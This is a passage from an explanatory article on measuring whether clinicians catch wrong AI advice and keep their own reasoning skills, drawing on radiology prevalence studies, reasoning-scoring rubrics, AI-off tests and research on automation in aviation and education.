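Some of that adjustment is sensible. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $C_F$ the cost of querying a correct output and $C_M$ the cost of missing a wrong one. A clinician who wanted to keep the total cost as low as possible would set the criterion at

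$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}\right).$$

Suppose $d'$ is 1.5 and a missed error costs ten times as much as a needless query.

| Invented example | Best $c$ | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 30% wrong | −0.97 | 96% | 59% |
| Practice with 2% wrong | 1.06 | 38% | 4% |

The same clinician, with the same ability to recognise errors, catches 96% of them in the test and 38% at work.

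Real people do change their criterion, but much less than this. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a US hospital over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, up from the usual 0.3%. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), although that difference could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

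The decision criterion, $c$, was about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory. By a rough calculation, that difference of 0.44 is very unlikely to be due to chance. An ideal observer would have shifted its criterion by about 3 for the same change in prevalence. Sensitivity, $d'$, was lower in the clinic, at 1.37 against 1.79, but that gap could easily be due to chance in a study this small. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not change radiologists' overall ability to separate diseased from healthy cases. If that holds for AI errors, $d'$ from a seeded test carries over to practice better than the catch rate does.

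The two settings differed in more than prevalence. For example, radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study, while those in the clinic believed they were reading for real patients. Evans and colleagues reply that this belief should have made the clinic radiologists more careful. *The message matters* lists many laboratory experiments in which people missed more targets as the targets became rarer, so the evidence for this pattern doesn't come from only one hospital.

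A seeded-error test changes how often the AI is wrong, whereas Evans and colleagues changed how often cancer appeared. Rarity could have a stronger effect with AI errors than with cancers, because clinicians also become complacent when an AI is highly reliable. But a test can also make clinicians look worse than they are, because they may take less care when no patient can be harmed. The catch rates of 83% in intensive care and 15.8% for hallucinations are therefore poor predictors of how often clinicians would catch errors on a ward, though the high share of errors in the tests should have raised these rates.

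At a realistic error rate of 2%, a clinician would have to review 1,000 outputs to see 20 wrong ones. That is too many for a laboratory test, so the testing would have to happen during ordinary clinical work.

### Threat images at airports and planted errors on the ward

Airport security has tested its staff during ordinary work for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it through, the screen shows that the threat was artificial. Supervisors can track the catch rate under real working conditions, and screeners get feedback on threats they might otherwise never see. The inserted images also make threats more common, which should make screeners more likely to flag them. The measured catch rate may therefore be too high for screeners who work without projection.

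*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats airport screeners and radiologists as facing the same problem of rare targets. But a gun projected onto a screener's X-ray image isn't in the bag, so missing it lets no gun through. A physician who misses a planted overdose may give it to a patient.

Planting wrong advice in real patients' care is hard to justify when a safer method exists. Software could withdraw the advice as soon as the physician signed it, but by then the physician might have told the family, phoned a colleague or ruled out the true diagnosis. The withdrawal might also fail. The patient would bear these risks without having agreed to them and without any benefit.

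Evans and colleagues gave old mammograms fictitious names, dates of birth and record numbers, and added them to the radiologists' queue as test cases. They left the advice on real patients unchanged and kept the test cases out of official reports. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal result for one, a message explained that the case was a test. The hospital's ethics board approved the study, and all 14 radiologists had agreed to take part. None reported recognising an inserted case. A hospital could use the same method to test whether clinicians notice wrong AI advice, by attaching a wrong output to an invented patient.

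The method takes a little of the radiologists' time away from real patients, which is easy to defend for 100 cases in nine months. It measures a department better than an individual, because each radiologist saw only about eight of the test cases. Half of the cases were cancers, so one miss would have lowered an individual's catch rate by about 25 percentage points. Evans and colleagues suggest that the method could become part of routine quality audits of individuals and groups, but judging individuals would take many more cases or several years.

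Staff should know in advance that test cases will appear, but not when. They should also learn the result right after each decision, including when they miss the error. The radiologists in Evans's study did not get this feedback. Without it, a clinician who has caught a few planted errors may conclude that the AI is unreliable and start rejecting good advice.

Hospitals can use invented patients to test clinicians on work that arrives in a queue, such as scans, pathology slides and perhaps patients' messages. Bedside care needs a patient who is physically present, so testing it still requires simulations like the one in intensive care, even though these contain an unrealistically high share of errors.

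## Asking clinicians to explain their decisions

When a physician accepts a correct AI output, the decision looks the same whether the physician checked the output against the patient or simply trusted it. Planting errors in the AI's output can reveal the difference, but only in cases where the AI is wrong. Evaluators can also ask the physician to explain the decision. A useful explanation covers which findings influenced the decision, which other diagnoses the physician rejected and why, and what would change the decision. Medical educators have several established methods for drawing out such explanations, but they developed these methods before software could write convincing explanations.

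### Scoring the written note

The Revised-IDEA score grades the part of an admission note in which the physician interprets the case. A rater gives up to ten points.

| Part of the note | Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | Key risk factors, main complaint, time course and precise medical terms, one point each |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | Possible diagnoses listed and explicitly ranked |
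| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | At least two objective findings |
| Explanation of alternatives | 0–2 | At least two objective findings about one alternative |

*Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (Schaye, Miller and colleagues, 2021) tested the score on 252 notes that 30 residents and fellows in New York had written between 2014 and 2017. Three physicians rated the same 50 notes and agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90), where 1 would be perfect agreement. Only 53% of the notes reached the panel's threshold for high quality, a score of 6, so weak notes were common before LLMs.

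A note can score 6 without explaining anything, by earning four points for the summary and two for a ranked list. The trainees averaged 3.37 out of 4 for the summary but only 0.49 out of 2 for explaining alternatives. An evaluator interested in reasoning should report the two explanation scores separately. The raters had no access to the full chart, so they didn't check whether the reasoning was accurate. Schaye and colleagues expect supervisors who use the tool to check accuracy as well.

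*Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2024) used the score to compare GPT-4 with 21 attending physicians and 18 residents on 20 simulated cases. The median scores were 10 for GPT-4, 9 for attendings and 8 for residents, according to MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*. Incorrect reasoning appeared in 13.8% of GPT-4's responses, 12.5% of the attendings' and 2.8% of the residents'. The counts are small (2.8% is about two responses), but the residents had both the lowest scores and the fewest errors, which shows how little the score depends on being right.

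Newer models score so close to the scale's maximum that it leaves little room to measure improvement. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same 20 cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. It earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attendings and 16 of 72 for residents. The physicians' scores came from the earlier study. O1-preview did not include a significantly larger share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses at triage than the physicians did.

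*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, objects that some of that paper's other rubrics add points for each item listed and subtract none for wrong or needless ones, which favours long answers. Revised-IDEA doesn't subtract points either, but it stops counting findings after two, so length helps less. The dispute about whether the model really reasons better matters little for measuring physicians, because a model can draft a note that earns full marks. A high score therefore no longer shows that the person who signed the note did any of the reasoning.

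An AI draft can also hide good reasoning. Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, surveyed 39 physicians and interviewed four. Those who used AI-generated notes rated how well the notes matched their own reasoning at 2.54 out of 5. Interviewees complained that AI summaries read coherently but left out unresolved doubts and how the patient had changed over time. The sample is small, and 15 of the 39 never used such notes, but the complaint is plausible. It means a bad AI-drafted note is also poor evidence that the physician who signed it reasoned badly.

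### Spoken reasoning, interviews and script concordance

Other methods question the clinician more directly. *Clinical reasoning assessment methods* (Daniel, Rencic and Durning, 2019) reviews how each method works and how far to trust its scores.

In a think-aloud protocol, clinicians say whatever passes through their minds while they work on a case, or immediately afterwards. They practise first, and the observer speaks only to encourage someone who has fallen silent. Researchers transcribe the recording and sort the statements into categories, such as proposing a diagnosis or discarding one. The work is slow and coders find it hard to agree on the categories, so the method is used mostly in research. If the AI's answer is already on the screen, clinicians may repeat the AI's reasoning as their own, so the recording is more informative if they talk about the case before the output appears.

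Chart-stimulated recall is an interview about a patient the clinician has recently treated. The evaluator reads the note, asks what the clinician was thinking at each step and gives feedback, which takes 25 to 35 minutes per patient. Raters with six months' training agree only moderately when they score the chart alone. The interview reveals things that are missing from the chart, but nobody knows how many patients an evaluator must cover to judge one clinician reliably. AI weakens this method because the note that prompts the questions may be an AI draft, and because the clinician can reread the AI's rationale before the interview and repeat it.

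A script concordance test measures how a new finding shifts a hypothesis. One sample item describes a 19-year-old woman with severe lower abdominal pain. The clinician is thinking of appendicitis, learns that her temperature is a normal 36.8 °C, and marks the change in likelihood on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts answers the same items. The usual credit for an answer is

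$$\text{credit} = \frac{\text{number of panellists who gave that answer}}{\text{number who gave the most popular answer}}.$$

Suppose six of ten panellists choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0. A clinician who answers −1 scores 1 point, −2 scores 0.5, 0 scores about 0.17, and a positive answer scores nothing. No rater has to interpret the answers, and 60 to 90 questions take about an hour. Scores are usually consistent within a test, but Daniel and colleagues note that reliability studies have generally ignored disagreement among panellists and changes between one sitting and the next.

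The format suits work with AI quite well, because the clinician starts from someone else's hypothesis and weighs it against evidence. It doesn't test whether the clinician would have thought of a different diagnosis. A chatbot can answer the items, so clinicians need supervision while they take the test. The answer key could also drift if panellists come to depend on the same AI as the clinicians taking the test.

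### Reasons found after the decision

Even a sincere explanation may not describe how the decision came about. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes the original experiment. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographed faces and picked the more attractive face in each. For three pairs, the researchers used a card trick to hand back the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

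The effect also occurs when a choice has a right answer. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* describes an experiment in which people watched films of mock crimes, picked the culprit from a line-up and then had to justify choosing someone they hadn't picked. Across choice-blindness experiments, more than 70% of participants typically miss the switch and endorse the altered result.

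None of these participants were clinicians making diagnoses, and comparable experiments in medicine are hard to find. Physicians might notice a swapped answer more often, because they can check it against the chart. Researchers could test this by having physicians diagnose written cases and later explain their answers from a summary in which a few of their diagnoses had been swapped for the AI's. Raters who didn't know which diagnoses were swapped would score the explanations. If the explanations for swapped diagnoses scored as well as the rest, a good explanation would be weak evidence that the physician had reached the decision independently.

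The closest medical evidence is less direct. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians planned treatment with several kinds of AI information available. Some ignored predicted outcomes they couldn't make sense of and justified their own thinking instead, which made them firmer in it. So AI can prompt people to justify their own thinking even when they reject its advice. This evidence comes from observing how clinicians talked through cases, so it can't show whether the reasons they gave caused their decisions.

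Many clinicians also want the AI to give reasons. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, nine of 20 interviewees said they would trust a recommendation more if it came with a rationale, and thought the rationale could help them discuss the decision with the patient. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that clinicians can legitimately use such rationales as evidence for a decision, which seems right if they check the evidence. The paper cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the software highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its output.

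But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost every type of AI explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give the advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The two findings are compatible, since a highlighted spot is easier to check than a paragraph of prose. An evaluator should therefore test whether clinicians have checked the AI's reasons, rather than mark them down for using those reasons.

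### Explanations that are harder to borrow

One safeguard is to have the clinician explain the case aloud with the vital signs, scans and laboratory results available, but without the AI's output or any note it drafted. Without the raw data, the interview would become a memory test. Oral examinations let examiners ask deep follow-up questions, but Daniel and colleagues report that examiners agree only moderately with one another and that a candidate's clothes can affect the score. A highly reliable score may require ten 30-minute cases per person. A hospital could more easily interview many physicians about one or two cases each and report only the department's average.

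A knowledgeable physician who approved the AI's output without thinking can still reason through the case for the first time during the interview. An oral explanation therefore tests whether the physician can reason about the case, but is much weaker evidence that they did so when they approved the output.

Asking for an explanation before the AI appears gets closer to that. The clinician writes down an initial answer, two findings that support it, the strongest alternative and one result that would change the plan. The software locks this entry before showing its output. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees may have rationalised past decisions. For research, they suggest a related method, in which physicians see a case in segments and give their reasoning at each stage.

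The clinician's explanation should stay out of the AI's input, because if the AI reads it first, its later agreement is not an independent check. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave models clinicians' diagnoses, some correct and some wrong, with supporting arguments. This input could push the models toward either accurate or harmful recommendations.

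Researchers can then look for reasons that appear only after the clinician has seen the AI's output. Some overlap with the AI's reasons is expected, because two competent readers of the same chart will cite many of the same findings. Researchers can account for this by randomly assigning some physicians not to see the output. In a hypothetical example, the AI cites a raised white cell count, and 60% of physicians who see its output mention the count in their final explanation, compared with 20% of those who don't. Seeing the output therefore led about 40% of physicians to cite the count. Whether that influence is good depends on whether the count matters in the case.

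*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes another approach, in which clinicians see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument, and must choose between them. The study was still collecting data when they described it. Clinicians report in a questionnaire whether they are prepared to defend their decisions to an external reviewer, which measures their willingness to do so rather than their ability. The design may encourage thought, but its weakness as a test of independent explanation is that clinicians can borrow either of the arguments they were shown.

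### Changing one finding in a chest pain case

Questions that change a finding in the case are harder to answer by repeating someone else's rationale. In an invented case, a 58-year-old smoker with high blood pressure arrives after two hours of chest pain. The pain was at its worst from the first second and goes through to his back. His systolic blood pressure is 170 in the right arm and 135 in the left. His ECG shows ST depression, a possible sign that the heart muscle is short of blood, and his troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is slightly raised.

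The AI suggests a heart attack and recommends heparin, which prevents clotting. But the patient has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and heparin could make the bleeding worse.

Dr Lane signs the AI's suggestion and explains: "A 58-year-old smoker with hypertension has had acute chest pain for two hours. A heart attack is most likely, given the ST depression and raised troponin. A clot in the lung is less likely because his oxygen level and heart rate are normal." This explanation would score ten out of ten on Revised-IDEA.

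Dr Osei explains: "The pain was abrupt and goes to his back, and the pressures in his arms differ by 35. I think this is a dissection, which can raise troponin too. A heart attack comes second. He needs a CT scan before any heparin." This explanation would lose at least a point for leaving out the risk factors.

| Altered finding (invented answers) | Dr Lane | Dr Osei |
|---|---|---|
| Troponin is normal | "I'd be less sure of a heart attack and repeat the test." | "I'd still scan him first." |
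| Blood pressure is equal in both arms | "No change. Give heparin." | "Dissection is less likely, but with that pain I'd still scan." |
| A CT scan has shown a normal aorta | "No change. Give heparin." | "Then I'd treat him for a heart attack." |

Lane's answer about troponin doesn't reveal the gap in Lane's reasoning, because the AI's rationale mentioned troponin. The answers to the other two questions show that Lane's plan never depended on whether the aorta was torn. Evaluators should therefore ask about findings that the rationale left out. They should start with the open question ("What would change your mind?"), because a question about arm pressures may give the diagnosis away. If the patient is real and still in the hospital, the evaluator has to speak up at once.

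As with planted errors, false alarms have to count too, so some alterations should make no difference, such as changing the patient's age from 58 to 59. A simple score is

$$R = P(\text{plan changes} \mid \text{decisive finding}) - P(\text{plan changes} \mid \text{irrelevant finding}).$$

A hypothetical test could score clinicians by taking the share of decisive findings that change their plan and subtracting the share of irrelevant findings that do. A clinician who changes the plan for eight of ten decisive findings and one of ten irrelevant ones scores 0.7, while one who changes it for nine decisive findings and seven irrelevant ones scores 0.2. A panel has to agree in advance which findings are decisive, and with only ten of each kind, the score is too imprecise to rank individuals. Script concordance tests are a partial precedent, but their reliability figures don't apply here because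 those tests add findings to a supplied hypothesis instead of altering the case behind the clinician's own decision.

### When experts decide well and explain badly

Experienced physicians often recognise a disease before they can say how. A senior lung specialist described to Yi and colleagues becoming concerned by subtle combinations of a patient's appearance, pace and breathing effort before having a full explanation. The 39 surveyed physicians rated their reliance on intuition at 3.62 out of 5. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that experts in general often give explanations that don't match how they reached a judgment. Daniel and colleagues warn that checklists in clinical examinations may fail to recognise expert performance.

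This is a good reason to mark the explanation and the decision separately. If a specialist makes the right decision but explains it poorly, the explanation alone is not evidence of lost skill. Hospitals also should not compare senior physicians' explanations with those of residents, who rely more on explicit frameworks and may explain simple cases better than their teachers.

Changing the findings in a case is a fairer test than asking for an explanation, because it requires the clinician to make a decision. An expert who works by recognition should respond when the pattern changes, even without being able to say why. The evaluator should present the altered case as a complete new chart or image, since asking the clinician to imagine a different finding may not trigger recognition. A specialist who changes decisions in the right places has shown sound judgment, even if the explanation is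 poor. If a specialist explains fluently but keeps the same plan regardless of the findings, they have probably learned the rationale without using it.

Poor explanations still cause problems, because the next doctor on shift can't check a hunch and a patient deciding about surgery needs reasons. A hospital can reasonably expect its specialists to improve their explanations, as long as it treats this as a matter of communication. Recognition is also a weaker justification for a poor explanation when the physician is a trainee or the problem is outside their field, because recognition comes from having seen many similar patients.

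## Setting unfamiliar cases without assistance

A physician who has seen hundreds of patients with pneumonia can usually recognise the next one, and may still do so after years of leaving harder problems to an AI. A test of familiar cases could therefore miss a decline in reasoning. Unfamiliar cases reveal more because the physician has to work them out. Setting them on paper or in a simulator puts no patient at risk and lets every physician face the same cases, which is impossible when a hospital withdraws the AI during the care of real patients.

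### What makes a case unfamiliar

The most obvious unfamiliar cases are those of rare diseases. For example, a young woman with repeated attacks of abdominal pain, dark urine and normal scans may have acute porphyria, a metabolic disorder. A physician who has never learned about porphyria can't reason their way to that diagnosis, so the case mainly tests knowledge. Scoring would be fairer if it also gave credit for noticing that the common explanations don't fit, ruling out the dangerous ones and asking the right specialist.

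A common disease with an unusual presentation is a better test of reasoning, because everyone taking the test knows the disease. An older patient with diabetes, for example, may have a heart attack with nausea and breathlessness but no chest pain. The physician has to consider the diagnosis even though its most familiar symptom is missing.

A hospital may care most about cases that the AI can't handle, because it depends on the physician for those. For example, a tool developed on adults may be unreliable for children. The stored output from a silent deployment can also supply real cases that the AI got wrong. Some of these will be just as hard for people, so the test should use the ones that specialists can solve unaided. The hospital also has to review the list of cases whenever the vendor updates the software.

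Under any of these definitions, a case that is unfamiliar to one physician may be routine for another. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) faced the same problem when they tested airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They set the flights at Memphis, an airport most of the pilots had never flown to. A hospital could ask physicians beforehand which conditions they manage regularly and leave those out of the test.

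A few familiar cases are still worth including for comparison. If scores fall only on the unfamiliar cases, physicians are probably relying on recognition and have become worse at reasoning through a case. A fall on both kinds could also mean that they were tired or didn't try.

### Building an AI-off test

Each test needs new cases, because a physician who remembers an answer from an earlier test will seem to have kept the skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a protocol for studying people who check factual claims with AI, has the same requirement. It also requires a delay between AI use and the test, so that researchers don't mistake a passing effect for a lasting one.

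The protocol requires researchers to state what help besides AI is allowed, because a physician with a textbook is taking a different test from one without. Allowing reference works is closer to ordinary practice, but they should be offline because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results.

The cases for the two sittings, Form A and Form B, should be equally difficult. Testing them on physicians at another hospital helps, but the match will never be exact. As a hypothetical example, if the share of physicians who solve a case varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, two randomly chosen forms of 20 cases will typically differ by about 6 points, which alone could look like a loss of skill. To correct for this, half of the physicians should take Form A before deployment and Form B after it, and the other half should do the reverse. If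 Form B is harder, it lowers the later scores of one half and the earlier scores of the other, so the difference cancels out in the average change.

Asking people not to use AI is not enough. In the first pilot of an experiment on programmers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. The researchers then switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording, and the recordings showed no further cheating. Physicians should therefore take the test in a supervised room, on a hospital computer, with their phones elsewhere.

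In another pilot, participants scrolled between questions and used the code in one to guess the answer to another, so Shen and Tamkin put the questions on separate pages. A medical test has the same weakness if question five mentions the treatment for the disease in question two.

The first sitting must happen before anyone gets the AI, and a comparison group that never gets it should take the test on the same dates.

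### Why one case predicts the next so poorly

In the 1970s, researchers watched physicians and students think aloud while they examined actors playing patients. They hoped to find a method of reasoning that experts used and students could learn. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* recounts that students used the same method as experts but had worse hypotheses. A person's performance on one case also did not predict their performance on another, a finding called case specificity. According to *Clinical Reasoning*, this is the most reproducible result in the field, and performance varies even between problems with the same diagnosis.

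*Effectiveness of SNAPPS for improving clinical reasoning in postgraduates* gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between scores on two cases, where 1 would mean that one score perfectly predicted the other. Missing a single difficult diagnosis therefore reveals very little about a physician's general ability.

Using more cases helps, because good and bad luck with particular cases partly cancels out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If $r$ is the reliability of a single case, here the average correlation between two cases, then a test of $n$ comparable cases has reliability

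$$R = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

$R$ is the correlation to expect between the scores of the same people on two tests of that length.

| Number of cases | Reliability if $r = 0.10$ | Reliability if $r = 0.30$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Examiners often want a reliability of at least 0.80 before making important decisions about a candidate. At the low end of the range, that takes 36 cases, or nine hours at 15 minutes each. The cases also have to be varied. Thirty-six versions of chest pain might give a very consistent score, but that score would only measure how well someone handles chest pain. *Assessing Clinical Reasoning* advises teachers to test reasoning repeatedly in different clinical contexts.

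### What 20 cases can detect

Reliability measures how well a test ranks people. A test that ranks individuals badly can still give a good estimate of a group's average, which is what a hospital needs to judge a deployment.

In an invented example, 40 clinicians each take 20 cases before the AI arrives and 20 different ones afterwards, and score about 70%. If every case is an independent chance to succeed, the standard error of one clinician's change in score is

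$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{20}} \approx 0.145,$$

or 14.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, 28 points either way. A clinician who scores 80% the first time and 55% the second may not have changed at all.

The standard error shrinks to $14.5/\sqrt{40}$, or about 2.3 points, for the average of all 40 clinicians. The true fall has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or roughly 6 points, for the hospital to have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. This allows only for sampling error. If the AI affects some clinicians more than others, the hospital will need to test more of them to draw conclusions about clinicians in general, as it would with endoscopists.

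A comparison group also adds noise. With 40 clinicians who get the AI and 40 who don't, the smallest detectable difference between the groups' changes rises from 6 points to about 9. Getting it back to 6 would take about 80 clinicians in each group, which is a lot for one department but feasible across several hospitals.

Adding cases is much less practical for judging one person, because reducing an individual's margin to 10 points would take about 160 cases at each sitting. A test of this kind is therefore suitable for evaluating a deployment but not for certifying an individual. A low score might justify offering someone a longer assessment, but it isn't good evidence that they have lost skill.

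### Experiments that took the AI away

Several randomised experiments outside medicine have given people AI, removed it and then tested them. In the first fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had lost the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had never had it. But flawed screening excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

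Liu and colleagues corrected this in two further experiments by testing everyone unaided at the start. In the second fractions experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had lost the AI solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for the others. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could be due to chance. In a reading comprehension experiment with 168 people, those who had lost the AI answered 76% of questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. Fan reports a loss of 0.42 standard deviations, which matches the reading experiment, but the loss in the second fractions experiment was only 0.20.

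How people used the AI may explain some of the loss. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Working alone later, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. These groups had similar scores at the start, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways, such as motivation.

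In a study of learning, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, but the difference in the paper, 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, is about 15 percentage points. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

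The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Within the AI group, the four who let the assistant write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These two groups are tiny, and again people had chosen how to use the AI.

Physicians' losses are unlikely to be the same size. Liu's participants used the AI for about a quarter of an hour, took the test immediately, and lost nothing by skipping a problem, whereas physicians have years of training and patients who need answers. Neither study showed that people had lost an established skill, because participants with AI had done less of the work on the earlier problems or tasks, and so had less practice than those without it. The results are therefore more relevant to residents, and to experienced physicians entering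 an unfamiliar field, than to specialists doing familiar work.

The designs of these studies transfer to medicine better than their numerical results do. Liu's unaided pretest, Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings and the random assignment in both studies would all work in a hospital. Skipping is also worth measuring, although a physician is more likely to order another scan or refer the patient than to leave a question blank. The test could offer those options and count how often physicians choose them when the case doesn't call for them.

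### Medical students and residents

The closest medical equivalents use students and simulated tasks. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) examines two of them. In an experiment by Vicente and colleagues, 86 medical students classified cases by the proportion of dark and light cells. One group had advice from a simulated AI that was accurate on most cases but always wrong on one difficult type. Both groups then worked without it.

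Students who had used the AI now got 26% of cases of that difficult type wrong, compared with 1% for students who had not. On new, evenly balanced cases, they chose the category that the AI's error favoured 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the other group. They made slightly fewer mistakes than the other group on the remaining cases. This looks like mis-skilling, in which people learn the AI's errors. An average over all cases would have hidden most of this effect, so a test should include several cases of any type that the AI is known to get wrong.

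Cabitza and Vicente studied 289 medical students who received different forms of AI support. One group was told after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Afterwards, without AI, this group scored 56% on cases that depended on a diagnostic criterion nobody had told them about. Students who had received only the AI's advice scored 48%, and those who had also seen its confidence scored 46%.

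Cabitza and Vicente interpret this as learning. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the right answer to all those cases was "positive", so students would also have scored higher if they had only become more likely to answer "positive". The feedback group did worse on the cases with known criteria, and overall accuracy was nearly the same in all three groups (65% to 66%). Using only positive cases creates the same problem as counting only the errors that a clinician catches. An AI-off test needs both cases where the tempting diagnosis is right and cases where it is wrong.

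Results are more favourable when the AI acts as a teacher. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised robot-assisted suturing of kidney wounds while software displayed the path an expert would take. They stayed ahead of the control group in three assessments without the guidance. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with diagnostic software scored 52 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The three groups were so small that one unusually good resident could change the result a great deal.

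*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) also reports better examination results for junior radiologists and trainees who learned with AI. Over four rounds, junior radiologists who learned with AI had a sensitivity of 86% to 90% for cleft lip and palate on fetal scans, compared with 77% to 83% for those taught conventionally.

Studies of other learners have found both lasting gains and no detectable effect. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, undergraduates who had used AI to study an unfamiliar topic scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate unaided test and 3.9 points higher a week later. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students with earlier access to AI got better homework marks but had no detectable advantage in the exam they took without it. Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment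 by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. If medicine is similar, the same tool could improve attending physicians' unaided work without improving that of residents.

A test for never-skilling should focus on the work the AI has been doing for the trainee. If residents get their differential diagnoses from a chatbot, the test should have them write one from scratch, because multiple-choice questions would supply ideas they may be unable to produce. Shen and Tamkin's debugging result suggests also asking residents to find the mistake in a colleague's treatment plan. Evaluators should then compare each resident's score with those of residents at the same stage who trained without the AI.

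### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airlines have worried about lost skills for much longer than hospitals have. Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. Their copilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out instructions but offered no advice.

The pilots' hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft, were mostly intact, even when the pilots seldom practised them. Their cognitive skills were weaker. All 16 had trained in navigating by radio beacons, but none still practised it. When they flew without the flight computer, only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb after an abandoned landing with no significant errors. Six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

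The researchers also made instruments fail and turned off the usual warnings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who didn't check the other altimeters. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling readings in their regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures, which is a good argument for using unfamiliar cases in medicine too.

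The study has no scores from before the pilots used automation and no comparison group that never used it, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Inattention may also have contributed, since pilots who more often reported thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors. Still, the contrast between hand-eye and cognitive skills agrees with experiments from the 1970s on pilots who had stopped flying for months. This contrast suggests that a physician might still recognise an abnormal scan but have trouble keeping track of a patient whose condition is changing. An AI-off test should therefore include cases that unfold over several decisions.

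Casner and colleagues note that under US rules, a pilot could go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but would lose the right to fly on instruments after six months. The US Federal Aviation Administration now advises pilots to switch off the autopilot regularly and fly by hand. *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, proposed in the *Guardian* that medical trainees similarly work through cases regularly without AI, because a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may relearn it, while one who never learned may never do so.

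Flying an aircraft by hand mainly exercises the skills that the pilots had kept. Casner and colleagues also recommend practicing navigation and failure diagnosis, or monitoring the automation more closely. Similarly, turning the AI off for an hour of routine cases may give physicians too little practice at the reasoning they are most likely to lose.

### Test sets for mammography readers

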